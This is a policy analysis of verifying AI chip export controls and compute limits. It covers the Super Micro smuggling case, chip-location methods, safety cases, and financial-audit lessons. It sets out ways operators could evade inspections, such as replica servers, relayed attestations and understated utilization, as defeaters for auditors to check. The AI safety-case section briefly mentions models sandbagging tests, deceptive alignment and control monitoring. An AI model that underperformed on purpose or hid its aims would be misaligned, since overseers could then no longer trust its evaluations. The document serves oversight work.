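The rule took effect on November 19, 2026. Data centers that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license to continue doing so, or they will "face future export restrictions". BIS is accepting comments until January 19, so the details could still change. According to its announcement, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule to bring remote access into line with the limits on physical shipments.

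### The Super Micro case

Prosecutors allege that smugglers fooled inspectors with fake servers. On March 19, 2026, the Justice Department announced charges against three men over a scheme to send AI servers to China. Singh, Freifeld and Nellis of Reuters identify them as Yih-Shyan Liaw, who co-founded the American server maker Super Micro and sat on its board; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a sales manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor. Police arrested Liaw and Sun that day, while Chang remained a fugitive. The company is not a defendant, as it said in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026). What follows is the prosecutors' account.

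The scheme involved servers worth about $2.5 billion in 2024 and 2025, according to CFO Dive. The servers went from the United States to Taiwan and then to a company in Southeast Asia, which used a logistics firm to repack them in unmarked boxes and send them to China. To hide this, the defendants put thousands of non-working replicas in the warehouse where the real servers were supposed to be.

Fortune (2026) reports that surveillance cameras filmed Sun and another person removing serial-number stickers with a hair dryer, putting them on the replicas and reboxing the replicas. They had allegedly used the replicas on Super Micro's own auditors before using them on Commerce Department inspectors in December 2025. During an inspection, one of the defendants pretended to be an assistant from a local law firm.

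Super Micro's compliance staff became suspicious as the orders grew. According to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), they put shipments on hold and started audits, but Liaw and Chang worked to lift the holds and undermine the review. If that is right, the company's controls detected the problem and two insiders overrode them. One of the two was a board member, which is a good reason for auditors to also report to someone outside the company.

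The case is less informative about inspections of working data centers, where servers have to draw power and answer requests. A replica can sit in a warehouse for months without anyone expecting it to run.

### What a serial number proves

An inspector who reads a serial number learns only that a label with that number is attached to a box or a machine. This will catch careless bookkeeping and smugglers who don't try to hide what they have done, but it doesn't establish that the chip inside is genuine, that it was there last week, or who has been using it.

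Replicas also undermine random sampling of serial numbers. If every missing chip has been replaced with a replica that carries the right serial number, and the inspector can't recognize the replicas as fakes, checking more serial numbers won't reveal that chips are missing.

Attestation is a much stronger test of identity. The inspector turns on the server and sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key stored in its hardware. The inspector checks the signature against the manufacturer's records. A replica has no key, so it can't produce the signature. Avellar and Grunewald suggest screening with serial numbers first and confirming with attestation, since attestation takes more time and equipment. If a tenth of the servers in a warehouse were replicas, testing 29 at random would give a 95% chance of finding at least one. If nearly all of them were replicas, testing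 one or two would probably be enough.

The signature shows that the genuine chip responded, but not where it is. A replica with a network connection could pass the random number to the real chip in China and send back its signature. Disconnecting the server from the network during the test would prevent this. Someone could also extract the real chip's key and put it in a replica, though that takes much more skill than moving a sticker. Even a perfect test covers only the day of the visit and doesn't identify the customer.

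### Ten methods and their ratings

Avellar and Grunewald rate ten methods that they think BIS, exporters or auditors could adopt within about a year. They consider how well each would work against state-backed buyers, companies that use shell firms, and brokers who resell chips to forbidden customers. A high rating means all three would struggle to evade the method. A sophisticated cheat could get around a method rated medium, and a cheat with moderate resources could defeat one rated low. Avellar and Grunewald based the ratings on their own judgment, not on tests.

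| Method | What the checker does | Rating | A way around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export documents | Traces a sample of chips through invoices and shipping records | Low | Forged papers |
| On-site inspection | Visits the site and checks chips against an inventory | High | Replicas and impostors |
| Remote video | Watches through fixed cameras | Medium | AI-generated video |
| Video walkthrough | Directs staff around the site over a live link | Medium | Staged rooms or AI-generated video |
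| Random return requests | Asks for particular chips to be sent in | High | Swapped serial numbers |
| Location by signal delay | Times a chip's reply to a trusted server | High | Rerouted signals or a compromised server |
| Fuller identity checks | Searches for a buyer's real owners | Medium | Shell companies missing from the data |
| Audits of identity checks | Confirms that the exporter did its checks | Medium | Customers the exporter never reports |
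| Line-of-business checks | Compares declared use with the customer's business | Low | A plausible front company |
| Compute provisioning audits | Adds up the computing each customer received | Medium | Several clouds at once |

The three methods rated high in the table all locate chips. No method for checking who uses the chips, or for what, is rated above medium. The November 2026 rule depends mostly on knowing who the users are, so BIS will have to enforce it with the lower-rated methods.

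#### On-site inspection

Before an inspection, the company would send the license, the end-use statement, a floor plan, an inventory with serial numbers and the names of the staff who would guide the visit. The inspectors would check the guides' credentials, pick a random sample of chips and compare them with the inventory. After the Super Micro indictment, Avellar and Grunewald added that inspectors should check the labels for signs of tampering and confirm that the machines work. The inspectors would also take photographs with the time and location attached.

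Inspectors often won't have a good inventory. BIS's records show how many chips exporters have shipped to a buyer over the years, but not how many are at a particular site now. Data centers in the Validated End User program have to keep inventory logs, and Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS could extend this duty to others. The high rating seems fair when inspectors choose the machines and turn them on, but it is too generous when they only read stickers in a warehouse.

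On-site visits are expensive, so Avellar and Grunewald would reserve them for high-risk exports and suspicious cases. Video could cover more sites. Each fixed camera would be in view of another and would sign its footage with a built-in key to show where it came from. On a live walkthrough, the auditor could ask staff to open a certain rack or hold up a code. Such requests make it harder to substitute a recording or an AI-generated video, but a replica would look as convincing on video as in person.

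#### Random return requests

BIS could ask an owner to send in particular chips instead of visiting to inspect them. It would pick serial numbers at random from a central registry, which doesn't exist yet, and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby American embassy, consulate or trade office. Staff there would confirm that the chips were genuine and send them back. A missing or late chip would lead to an investigation.

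Avellar and Grunewald argue that this would be little trouble for operators, who already replace broken chips. They cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia A100 and H100 chips in which about 0.45% needed replacing each year. BIS could also lend the owner a spare while it examines the original.

The burden is smaller for larger sites. BIS would need to request 29 chips to have a 95% chance of noticing that a tenth of a site's chips are missing. That's trivial for a site with 100,000 chips, which replaces about 450 a year anyway, but it's more than three times the number that a site with 2,000 chips usually replaces in a year. Newer chips that share a board and a liquid-cooling system may also be harder to remove.

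Smugglers could still meet the deadline, because a courier could fly a chip from southern China to Singapore in about four hours and hand it to a local delivery company. Repeating this for every request would be tedious, and someone in China would have to remove the right chip from a working cluster each time. Nobody has used return requests to enforce export controls, and a trial in one country would be a better basis for a high rating than judgment alone. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few places with a high risk of diversion, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia. The embassies would need secure storage and staff who can recognize a fake chip.

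#### Location by signal delay

A chip can also help show where it is. A trusted server at a known location, called a landmark, sends the chip a challenge, and the chip signs a reply with its secret key. The signal can't travel faster than light, so the time it takes sets a limit on how far away the chip can be. Signals in optical fiber cover about 200 km per millisecond and have to go there and back:

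Maximum distance in km = 100 × round-trip time in milliseconds

If a landmark server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip after 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 400 km away along the fiber. Southern China is roughly 2,000 km from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 20 milliseconds through fiber, or 13 over a perfect radio link. A fast reply is therefore strong evidence that the chip is outside China, as long as the chip's key and the landmark server are secure.

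A slow reply proves little about a chip's location, because it might come from China or from Malaysia over a roundabout route. Operators can add delay on purpose, and if BIS accepted slow replies, a smuggled chip could pass as one with a bad connection. A dishonest operator could also use a private link faster than the ordinary internet to make a chip seem closer than it is, or take over a landmark and falsify the response times. Avellar and Grunewald suggest placing many landmarks near high-risk countries and registering each chip at a particular site.

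The cost to the industry is low, with estimates of under $1 million to develop the software and $2.5–12.5 million a year to run the landmarks. Developers have built a basic prototype for the H100, and Nvidia has confirmed it is working on its own version, which will reportedly appear first on its Blackwell chips.

The method only works on chips that are running and online. In the Super Micro case, real servers still in their boxes would not have responded, and neither would the replicas. But if thousands of chips did not respond for months after delivery, BIS would have good reason to send an inspector to plug them in. The method can't detect remote use, because a chip in Malaysia responds equally fast whether the customer is Malaysian or Chinese.

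### Who would do the checking

BIS can't carry out all these checks itself. Avellar and Grunewald describe it as a small agency with outdated technology. The Trump administration has asked Congress for $450 million for BIS in fiscal year 2027, about 1.4% of what Stargate Abilene cost, but Avellar and Grunewald don't expect even that to be enough.

Their main proposal is for BIS to accredit private auditors to inspect sites and review exporters' customer checks. BIS could also make an audit a condition of export. The auditors would upload standard reports to an online platform, where software would compare them with licenses and shipping records, and BIS staff would investigate the high-risk cases. No such accreditation system exists yet. If replicas also deceived Super Micro's own auditors, as alleged, BIS would probably have to set rules for how auditors test the machines as well as for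 who may conduct audits.

BIS has no general right to enter a building in another country, but it can make inspections a condition of supplying chips, as it does in the Validated End User program. An operator that wants more chips next year has a strong reason to agree, but one that already has enough, or can buy them elsewhere, has much less reason to.

The Chip Security Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress, would make the Commerce Department require location verification on exported advanced chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. The bill doesn't specify a technique, so signal delay could be used.

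Operators may do some of the checking themselves. G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, is developing an assurance framework for data centers in Pax Silica, a US-led partnership on AI supply chains. The framework is meant to show more clearly what the chips are doing, which is where the other methods are weakest. BIS would still need someone independent to check the records, because G42 buys American chips.

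## Safety cases, from oil platforms and aircraft to AI

Export inspectors collect inventories, shipping papers and customer lists, but nobody has to explain why these records are enough to show that the chips were used as promised. In a safety case, the operator has to give that explanation. Engineers in nuclear power, offshore oil, rail and military aviation have written safety cases for decades, with mixed results.

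### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

A safety case starts with a top claim, such as "this aircraft is acceptably safe for this mission". The claim is too broad to test directly, so the author divides it into subclaims, and divides those again until each rests on evidence, such as a measurement or a test result. At each link in this structure, the author explains why the subclaims or evidence underneath are enough to support the claim above. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, calls these links argument steps.

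In Rushby's example, an engineer argues that an aircraft component is safe by showing that it is safe in the air, on the ground and in the transition between the two. This argument assumes that the component has no other modes. A defeater is a reason the argument might fail, and here it could be a mode that nobody considered, such as maintenance with the power on. Defeaters can also undermine the evidence, for instance if a test instrument was faulty. The engineer can answer a defeater with more evidence, a design change or a narrower claim. The reader needs to know about any defeater that remains unanswered.

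Rushby describes the steps in even a good safety case as inductive, meaning that they give strong reasons to believe a claim without proving it. He finds no generally agreed way to measure how strong such an argument is.

Authors often draw the argument as a diagram. The two common notations are Claims-Argument-Evidence, from the consultancy Adelard, and Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), from the University of York. They look similar, but Claims-Argument-Evidence puts more weight on the written justification for each step, and GSN on the overall structure. REF's *The Goal Structuring Notation* describes how the York researchers first tried to apply the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of argument directly. They developed GSN because engineers needed to show their reasoning at several levels of detail. Rushby complains that neither notation has fully defined symbols, so two readers can interpret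 the same diagram differently.

The main alternative to a safety case is a fixed list of requirements. Makers of the most critical software for commercial airplanes have to meet 71 objectives, but don't have to explain why meeting them makes the software safe. The list has an excellent record. According to Rushby, investigators have traced no serious airplane incident to faulty software, although they have traced some to faulty requirements for it. Such lists work well when new systems resemble old ones. Checks on AI data centers have no comparable record, which is a good reason to ask operators to also explain why meeting the requirements would make their systems safe.

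### Piper Alpha and the Cullen inquiry

Safety cases began in the nuclear industry in the 1950s, according to *Safety Cases* by Habli, Alexander and Hawkins. Tim Kelly's *Introduction to Safety Cases* (2011) lists the 1950s accident at Britain's Windscale nuclear site among the disasters that made industries rethink how they managed safety. Their existing safety standards were often prescriptive codes. The UK formally introduced safety cases for nuclear sites in 1965.

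On July 6, 1988, a fire destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the North Sea, and killed 167 workers. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, recommended safety cases. Peter Wilkinson, who regulated North Sea platforms for the UK's Health and Safety Executive after the disaster, explains why in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*. Platforms differed too much in design, equipment and ownership for one set of rules to fit them all, and rule-makers could not have kept up with new technology. Cullen wanted operators to follow some fixed rules and also to argue that their own platforms were safe.

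Under the system that followed in the early 1990s, an operator can't run a platform without a safety case. The regulations set out what the safety case must cover, but the operator chooses the arguments and the regulator challenges them. The operator has to reduce risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable", which in practice means until the cost of reducing them further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

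Operators of AI data centers are in a similar position, since their chips, networks and customers differ and change quickly. But an oil platform operator who overlooks a gas leak can lose the platform, whereas a data center operator might profit from a hidden training run.

### The Nimrod safety case

The Royal Air Force had a completed safety case for the Nimrod, a British military reconnaissance aircraft, when one of the fleet, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan on September 2, 2006. Haddon-Cave (2013) recounts in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* that shortly after XV230 refueled from a tanker aircraft, the crew received fire and smoke warnings almost simultaneously. The aircraft lost cabin pressure within a minute, and within two minutes the camera operator reported flames on the right-hand side. The pilots turned toward Kandahar. Six minutes after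 the first fire warning, XV230 exploded at about 3,000 feet, killing all 14 people on board. The fire had started in a compartment that the crew couldn't reach and that had no automatic fire suppression.

Charles Haddon-Cave, then a barrister specializing in aviation, led the independent inquiry that published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). He concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed during the refueling and ignited on a duct carrying air at about 400 degrees. The executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, traces the danger to three design decisions. The manufacturer fitted the duct in about 1969, the manufacturer's successor added a cooling system to it in about 1979, and a permanent refueling modification followed in about 1989. Fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s caused little alarm. In November 2004, while work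 on the safety case was still under way, a duct ruptured on another Nimrod.

That work lasted from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage from the review quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books. The defense company BAE Systems did the first two phases and a team at the Ministry of Defence did the third, with another company, QinetiQ, as independent adviser.

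All three organizations failed. BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". These included Hazard H73, the risk of a catastrophic fire from the duct. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that it had finished the job and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards were unresolved. The ministry's team did not read the reports carefully and later classed H73 as "Tolerable". QinetiQ approved the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports.

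Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. That assumption led the people involved to treat the safety case as paperwork. He concluded that a careful safety case would have found the danger and prevented the loss. This seems right, because the engineers had already listed the fatal hazard under a number and only needed to assess it properly.

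The Nimrod safety case was also poorly prepared. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), Haddon-Cave says that nobody who flew or maintained Nimrods at their home base helped prepare it, and very few people there knew it existed. Officials signed it off during a slide presentation.

He found similar problems in other military safety cases. Consultants who might never have seen the aircraft wrote long documents, partly to justify their invoices. They gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones and described old aircraft as if they were new. Auditors checked that the consultants had followed the right process, not whether the argument was sound. A former railway inspector had already made the same complaint to Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, saying that auditors chased paper trails instead of checking what was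 happening on the ground.

Haddon-Cave still calls safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly. He wanted the ministry to rename them "risk cases", so that authors would look for risks instead of assuming safety. He also recommended writing them in-house, keeping them short and giving front-line staff a major role. The ministry reviewed and rejected the idea of risk cases, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026).

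A data center's technicians know best which cables and machines an inspector might overlook, so they should help write the safety case. But their employer, the operator, is also the party under suspicion, so someone else has to challenge the case. That person could start with the list of unresolved hazards, where a careful reader would have found H73.

### Confirmation bias

The best-known criticism of safety cases centers on confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, advised the presidential commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, at a time when many people were suggesting that the United States adopt safety cases for offshore drilling. She studied them and argued against adopting them in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). She summarized her objections in *NYTimes: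 The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers.

Leveson argues that people whose task is to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and that reviewers who read a persuasive argument have the same bias. She thinks fixed procedures avoid this because engineers who follow them don't choose what to tell the regulator. Hobbs (2015) supports part of her argument in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, which reports that researchers have found it extremely difficult, or even impossible, to keep the bias out of a safety case. The engineers who thought the Nimrod was "safe anyway" are an example of it.

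Wilkinson replies that British and Australian regulators challenge safety cases rigorously for this reason. He adds that fixed rules also contain an argument, that anyone who follows them will be safe, but nobody has to defend it. Tracy White, who took part in the mailing-list discussion, made a similar point about engineers who say a system is safe because they did x, y and z, without explaining why that was enough. Another engineer, in *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, saw no difference in how assessors approached safety cases and civil aviation certification, though this was only a personal impression.

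Leveson seems right about the bias but too optimistic about procedures. The people who write a procedure decide what engineers will measure, and they can have the same blind spots. Squair (2014) proposed a more promising remedy, "pitiless" reviews by people with no stake in the result. He would trust a safety case even more if the people writing it had to argue that the system was unsafe.

Regulators' limited expertise is a separate problem. Leveson describes a European regulator who accepted companies' risk calculations because their systems had become too complex for his staff to understand. He had no answer when she asked how the staff could tell whether the calculations were reasonable.

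She also doubts that the United States would hire enough people. Norway had about 100 specialists for 105 offshore installations, while American agencies had about 60 inspectors for 3,500. The number of inspectors may matter less for AI, because there are far fewer very large data centers than oil installations. Finding inspectors with the right expertise could be harder, since many of the people who would know how to hide a training run probably work for the companies under review.

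### Whether safety cases reduce accidents

No one has shown that safety cases reduce accidents. Habli and colleagues, who work on safety cases at the University of York, call the evidence for the method's value "poor". The main study of its effectiveness relied on published literature and interviews with practitioners about their own experience. The York researchers consider reports on big projects that used safety cases little more than detailed anecdotes.

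A good experiment would be hard to design. Major disasters are rare, so even a large improvement could take decades to show up in the statistics. Companies are unlikely to pay for two safety programs on the same project just to compare them. Records of minor injuries don't help much either, because they have little to do with the risk of an explosion.

Comparisons between industries and countries can mislead too. Leveson notes that civil aviation and the US Navy's program for keeping submarines watertight have some of the best safety records without using safety cases. But Wilkinson points out that the submarine fleet consists of a few similar classes under one organization, which makes fixed rules practical. Leveson also says that Britain, which has a good record on workplace safety, was already ahead a century before safety cases existed. She wrote that offshore oil had much higher accident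 rates after adopting them. Wilkinson answers that she gave no source and that North Sea data do not support this.

The best evidence in favor is more modest and comes from a 2003 literature review by the consultancy Vectra, which Wilkinson quotes. The review found good support for the view that the British rules had improved how companies identified and controlled hazards. Some organizations had never examined their operations so systematically before. Opinions were mixed on whether safety culture had improved, and some companies questioned whether the benefits justified the cost. Wilkinson helped develop the offshore system, so he isn't a neutral judge of it, but better control of hazards is a plausible benefit even if nobody can measure its effect on accidents.

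It may also be the most important benefit at a data center, because an operator that has to explain how its log covers every chip might discover that some chips are missing from it.

### Safety cases for AI models

AI researchers started adapting safety cases to the most capable models in 2024. Feakins and colleagues trace much of this work to two papers, one by Clymer and colleagues and one by Buhl and colleagues. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, made safety cases part of its research agenda that year and has since published templates and sketches. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included safety cases in their safety frameworks. In a 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that catastrophic harm from misalignment of its models was unlikely.

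One of the institute's templates is for an "inability" argument, whose top claim is that a model can't give meaningful help with cyberattacks. The developer argues that its tests are a good substitute for real attacks, and offers the model's poor results as evidence. Possible defeaters are that the model did badly on purpose, or that users could get better results with tools the testers didn't try. The institute has also sketched a "control" argument, in which the developer claims that its monitoring and restrictions would prevent serious harm even if the model tried to cause it.

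Such arguments are harder to make for an AI model than for an aircraft. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, explain that aircraft engineers design a system to a specification and can then check it, while AI developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training. Testers often have no correct answer to compare a model's output with, so they settle for showing that the model is no worse than the person or system it replaces. A developer may also change a model without telling the companies that build on it. Lee and colleagues propose reusable templates for safety cases and continuous updates to them, and illustrate both with an AI system that helps a government evaluate bids for contracts.

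Feakins and colleagues argue that AI researchers use the term "safety case" but leave out much of the method. In most of the AI work they reviewed, the developer tests a finished model, finds no dangerous behavior and argues that the model is safe to release. They compare this with calling an aircraft safe because it didn't crash during testing. In established practice, engineers start the safety case at the beginning of development and maintain it until the system is retired, so they can show how their design choices reduced each hazard.

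They also criticize the arguments in some AI safety cases. A safety case, unlike a collection of test results, is supposed to explain why its evidence is sufficient. The cyberattack template cites evidence directly for the claim that a system poses no risk of novel attacks, but does not give that explanation.

Feakins and colleagues drew a GSN diagram for two hazards to show what they would prefer. One is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training while pursuing other aims, and the other is help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each, the diagram covers measures during development, at release and afterward.

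The criticism of the missing argument steps is convincing, but it is less clear that AI models would be safer if developers copied established practice in full. Habli co-wrote both this criticism and the earlier paper that called the evidence for safety cases poor. AI developers also know much less than aircraft engineers about how a design choice will affect the finished product. Still, a developer that starts its safety case early can change how it trains the model. If it waits until just before release, it can do little more than add safeguards or postpone the release.

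### A safety case for one quarter at a data center

Suppose the operator of the example site with 100,000 accelerators claims that no training run above 10²⁵ FLOP took place there last quarter. This is in one respect easier to support than a claim about a model's abilities, because an auditor can count chips and trace cables. But a dishonest operator will look for gaps in the argument, a problem that accidental hazards such as fuel leaks don't pose. Feakins and colleagues note that safety cases and security cases have historically been separate fields. Whoever writes this case needs to think like a security engineer and write each defeater as a plan for cheating.

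The safety case's claim should count all the computation in any training run that was active at the site during the quarter, including work done earlier or elsewhere and the generation of answers that the model learns from. Otherwise, an operator could perform 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP of a run in March and the same amount in April, then truthfully say that neither quarter contained 10²⁵ FLOP of training.

At 40% utilization, the site performs about 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, using 216 million chip-hours. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP needs about 6.9 million chip-hours, or 3.2% of the total. The operator argues that the site had no other chips, that the log accounts for nearly all the chip-hours, that the log describes the jobs accurately, and that no run continued elsewhere. If all four subclaims are true, too few chip-hours were left for a forbidden run.

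| Subclaim | Evidence | Strongest defeater |
|---|---|---|
| Chip inventory: the site had the 100,000 listed chips and no others | Delivery records, a physical search, attestations from random chips, power readings | About 3,200 unlisted chips ran all quarter on an unmetered supply |
| Log totals: no logged run exceeds the limit, and fewer than 6.9 million chip-hours are unexplained | Protected log, customers' bills, meters on servers | Declared jobs ran faster than the log says, which left time for a hidden one |
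| Sampled jobs: the jobs were what the log says | Replays of work from 300 random chips and moments | The stored work is genuine, but the chip spent part of the logged time on something else |
| Outside links: no run here began or continued at another site | Records from taps on every link, checks on equipment entering and leaving | Someone carried a partly trained model in or out on a disk |

#### Chip inventory and outside links

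Attestations can confirm that the listed chips are genuine, but they can't reveal an unlisted one. To rule out a hidden cluster, inspectors would have to search the building and trace its power supply. At 2 kilowatts per chip, 3,200 extra chips would need more than 6 megawatts and a lot of cooling. The operator might hide that load in the electricity bill of a 200-megawatt site, but couldn't easily hide the equipment from inspectors walking through the halls. With enough access, the auditor could answer this defeater fairly well.

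Moving a model by disk is harder to rule out, because a model with one trillion parameters fits on a pocket-sized drive. Searching everyone who leaves might deter employees, but an operator that wanted to move a model could arrange to bypass the guards. The other site's logs could provide evidence if auditors had access to them. Without that access, the operator might do better to drop the subclaim and make a claim only about training done at this site.

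#### Sampled jobs

With 300 random draws, the auditor would have about a 99% chance of catching a run that used 3.2% of the site's chip-hours, even if the replay failed to detect it half the time.

But the replay only confirms that the stored job produces the stored result, and doesn't show how long the chip needed to run it. Suppose the log records an hour for a job that took the chip 50 minutes. The operator can hand over genuine records for the whole hour, and the auditor will find nothing wrong with them. So the sampling depends on the same information as the log totals.

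#### Why the log totals are weakest

The log totals are the weakest part of this case because they depend on utilization, which auditors can't measure precisely enough. If the log records 40% utilization but the declared jobs ran at 41.3%, the operator could finish them early and use the time saved for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP.

Suppose an auditor thinks the inventory subclaim has a 5% chance of being false, the subclaim about log totals 30%, and each of the others 10%. The chance that at least one is false is then between 30% and 55%, depending on how often they would be false together. Halving the doubt about the inventory would barely lower that range, because most of the doubt comes from the log totals. If a subclaim is false, the argument no longer rules out a forbidden run, though one may not have taken place.

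The operator could make the log totals more reliable by letting the auditor time samples of the declared jobs on identical chips. It could also send the auditor hashes of intermediate results every few minutes, which would make it harder to stretch a 50-minute job to an hour. Power readings might show the periodic pattern of a hidden training run. These measures would reduce the uncertainty about utilization, but probably not to one percentage point.

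An honest author might therefore change the claim from "no training run above 10²⁵ FLOP" to "no training run above 10²⁶ FLOP". To hide a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the operator would have to run the declared jobs at about 53% utilization while reporting 40%, and timing tests have a much better chance of detecting a difference that large. The operator could defend the new claim with the existing evidence but would need better evidence to defend the original one.

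#### When to reopen the case

A safety case can become wrong without anyone editing it. *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* reports that many engineers struggle to keep cases up to date because they have no methodical way to trace how a change affects the argument. It proposes following the links in the goal structure from whatever has changed to the claims that depend on it.

Suppose the operator installs new software that lets the declared jobs run at 45% utilization instead of 40%. The auditor's timing tests are now out of date, so they no longer support the log totals or the sampled jobs. If the auditor kept using the old figure, the operator could hide almost four runs of 10²⁵ FLOP. The chip inventory is unaffected, and nobody needs to repeat the physical search.

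The operator and the auditor could agree in advance to reopen the case after any of these events:

- chips arrive, leave or go for repair in unusual numbers;
- a new number format or clock setting changes the chips' speed;
- the operator adds an outside link, or a new customer starts scheduling its own jobs;
- more replays fail than the agreed error rate allows;
- researchers publish a way to forge attestations or logs;
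- an employee reports unlogged work;
- lawmakers change the threshold or the definition of a training run.

Some of these events would also cast doubt on the safety cases for earlier quarters. If researchers found in June that someone could have forged the attestations since January, the auditor would have to reconsider the first-quarter case, and could do so only if the operator had kept the evidence.

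The Nimrod review suggests a few rules for deciding whether to accept the case. The technicians who run the halls should help write it. The open defeaters should be on the first page, and the auditor should read the evidence before any meeting to approve the case. As Squair's remedy implies, a separate team should try to argue that a forbidden run took place. If the team can describe a way to hide such a run that the evidence doesn't rule out, the auditor shouldn't accept the claim that none took place.

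## Financial audit and its transfer to AI companies

Someone outside the company has to decide whether to accept its safety case. According to Brundage and colleagues, financial auditors have made similar decisions about company accounts since the 19th century, when investors began sending large sums abroad to finance American railroads. Auditors read confidential records and publish conclusions that people without access to those records rely on. Anyone designing audits of AI companies can learn from financial auditors' methods and scandals.

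### How a financial audit works

A company's managers write its financial statements, and the auditor checks them. Each line contains several claims, which auditors call assertions. If the accounts show that customers owe $500 million, the managers are asserting that these debts exist, that the company owns them, that customers will pay roughly that amount, and that the list is complete. To test whether a debt exists, the auditor picks it from the ledger and asks the customer to confirm it. To test whether the ledger is complete, the auditor starts from other evidence, such as delivery notes, and checks that each item appears in the ledger.

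Managers who want to look successful tend to invent income and hide debts. A dishonest data center operator would treat computing like debt and report less of it than there was. Auditors look for hidden debts by writing to banks and suppliers and by examining payments made after the end of the year. At a data center, they could write to the power company, the chip sellers and the customers.

Auditors look for material misstatements rather than checking the accounts to the last dollar. A misstatement is material if it could reasonably change the decisions of someone who relies on the accounts. A common rule of thumb puts the threshold at about 5% of yearly profit before tax, which is $10 million for a company that earns $200 million. Smaller misstatements can also be material, for instance if they hide a crime or turn a loss into a reported profit.

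A percentage threshold works for investors because a $10 million error matters less at a bigger company. It would work poorly for compute because a hidden model is just as dangerous when the site that trained it is large. At the example site, 5% of a year's computing is about 6.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, enough for six training runs at the EU threshold. The audit threshold should therefore be a fixed amount of compute, like the IAEA's significant quantity for nuclear material.

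Materiality also determines how much the auditor has to sample. Auditors often pick random dollars instead of random invoices, which makes a $1 million invoice a thousand times as likely to be picked as a $1,000 one. If $10 million of the $500 million were false, a sample of 150 random dollars would have a 95% chance of including at least one from a false debt. Sampling chip time instead of log entries applies the same technique to compute-use logs.

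A full audit ends with the auditor signing an opinion. It gives reasonable assurance, meaning high but not absolute confidence, that the statements are fair "in all material respects". A review is cheaper and gives only limited assurance. The reviewer mostly questions managers and compares figures, then reports finding nothing that suggests a material error.

An auditor who finds a serious problem can qualify the opinion or state that the accounts are wrong. An auditor who can't get enough evidence can decline to give an opinion, which investors treat as bad news. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to similarly draw negative conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason. They also suggest that lead auditors sign their findings, because requiring signatures has improved results in financial auditing.

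### Enron and Arthur Andersen

Enron, an American energy company, went bankrupt in December 2001 after admitting that it had overstated its profits for years. It had used partnerships, some run by its finance chief, to keep debts out of its accounts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest accounting firms in the world, had approved the accounts. Andersen employees shredded documents about Enron as the scandal broke, and a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction three years later, but by then the firm had lost its clients.

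Andersen had two reasons to be lenient with Enron. Enron paid for the audit and could hire another firm the next year, and it also bought consulting from Andersen. Brundage and colleagues put the fees at $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, and note that the consulting put Andersen in a position to audit work it had helped design. A firm that audited a data center's compute-use log after designing it would have the same conflict, because reporting a gap in the log would mean criticizing its own work.

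The Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 barred auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the public companies they audit. But companies still pay their own auditors, and audits still miss fraud. In 2020 the German payments company Wirecard admitted that €1.9 billion it had reported in bank accounts probably did not exist. Its auditor had approved its financial statements for years.

Financial auditors promise only reasonable assurance, though many people believe that an audit rules out fraud. Brundage and colleagues conclude that audits have a weak record of detecting deliberate fraud. They think AI auditors should either say openly that they don't check for some kinds of deception or use much deeper access to look for them.

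### Inspecting the auditors

The Sarbanes–Oxley Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects auditors. Every year it inspects firms with more than 100 public-company clients, and it inspects smaller firms at least every three years. Inspectors review a selection of past audits, most chosen by risk and some at random. Their main measure is the share of these audits in which the auditor signed the opinion without enough evidence, whether or not the accounts were correct.

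In 2025 the PCAOB's staff examined parts of 780 audits at 143 firms. Jha (2026), in *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025*, gives these deficiency rates:

| Audit firms | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All inspected firms | 38% | 23% |
| The four largest US firms (the "Big Four") | 20% | 8% |
| US firms outside the global networks, more than 100 clients | 52% | 18% |
| US firms outside the global networks, 100 clients or fewer | 53% | 32% |
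| Foreign firms in the global networks | 24% | 26% |
| Other foreign firms | 76% | 58% |

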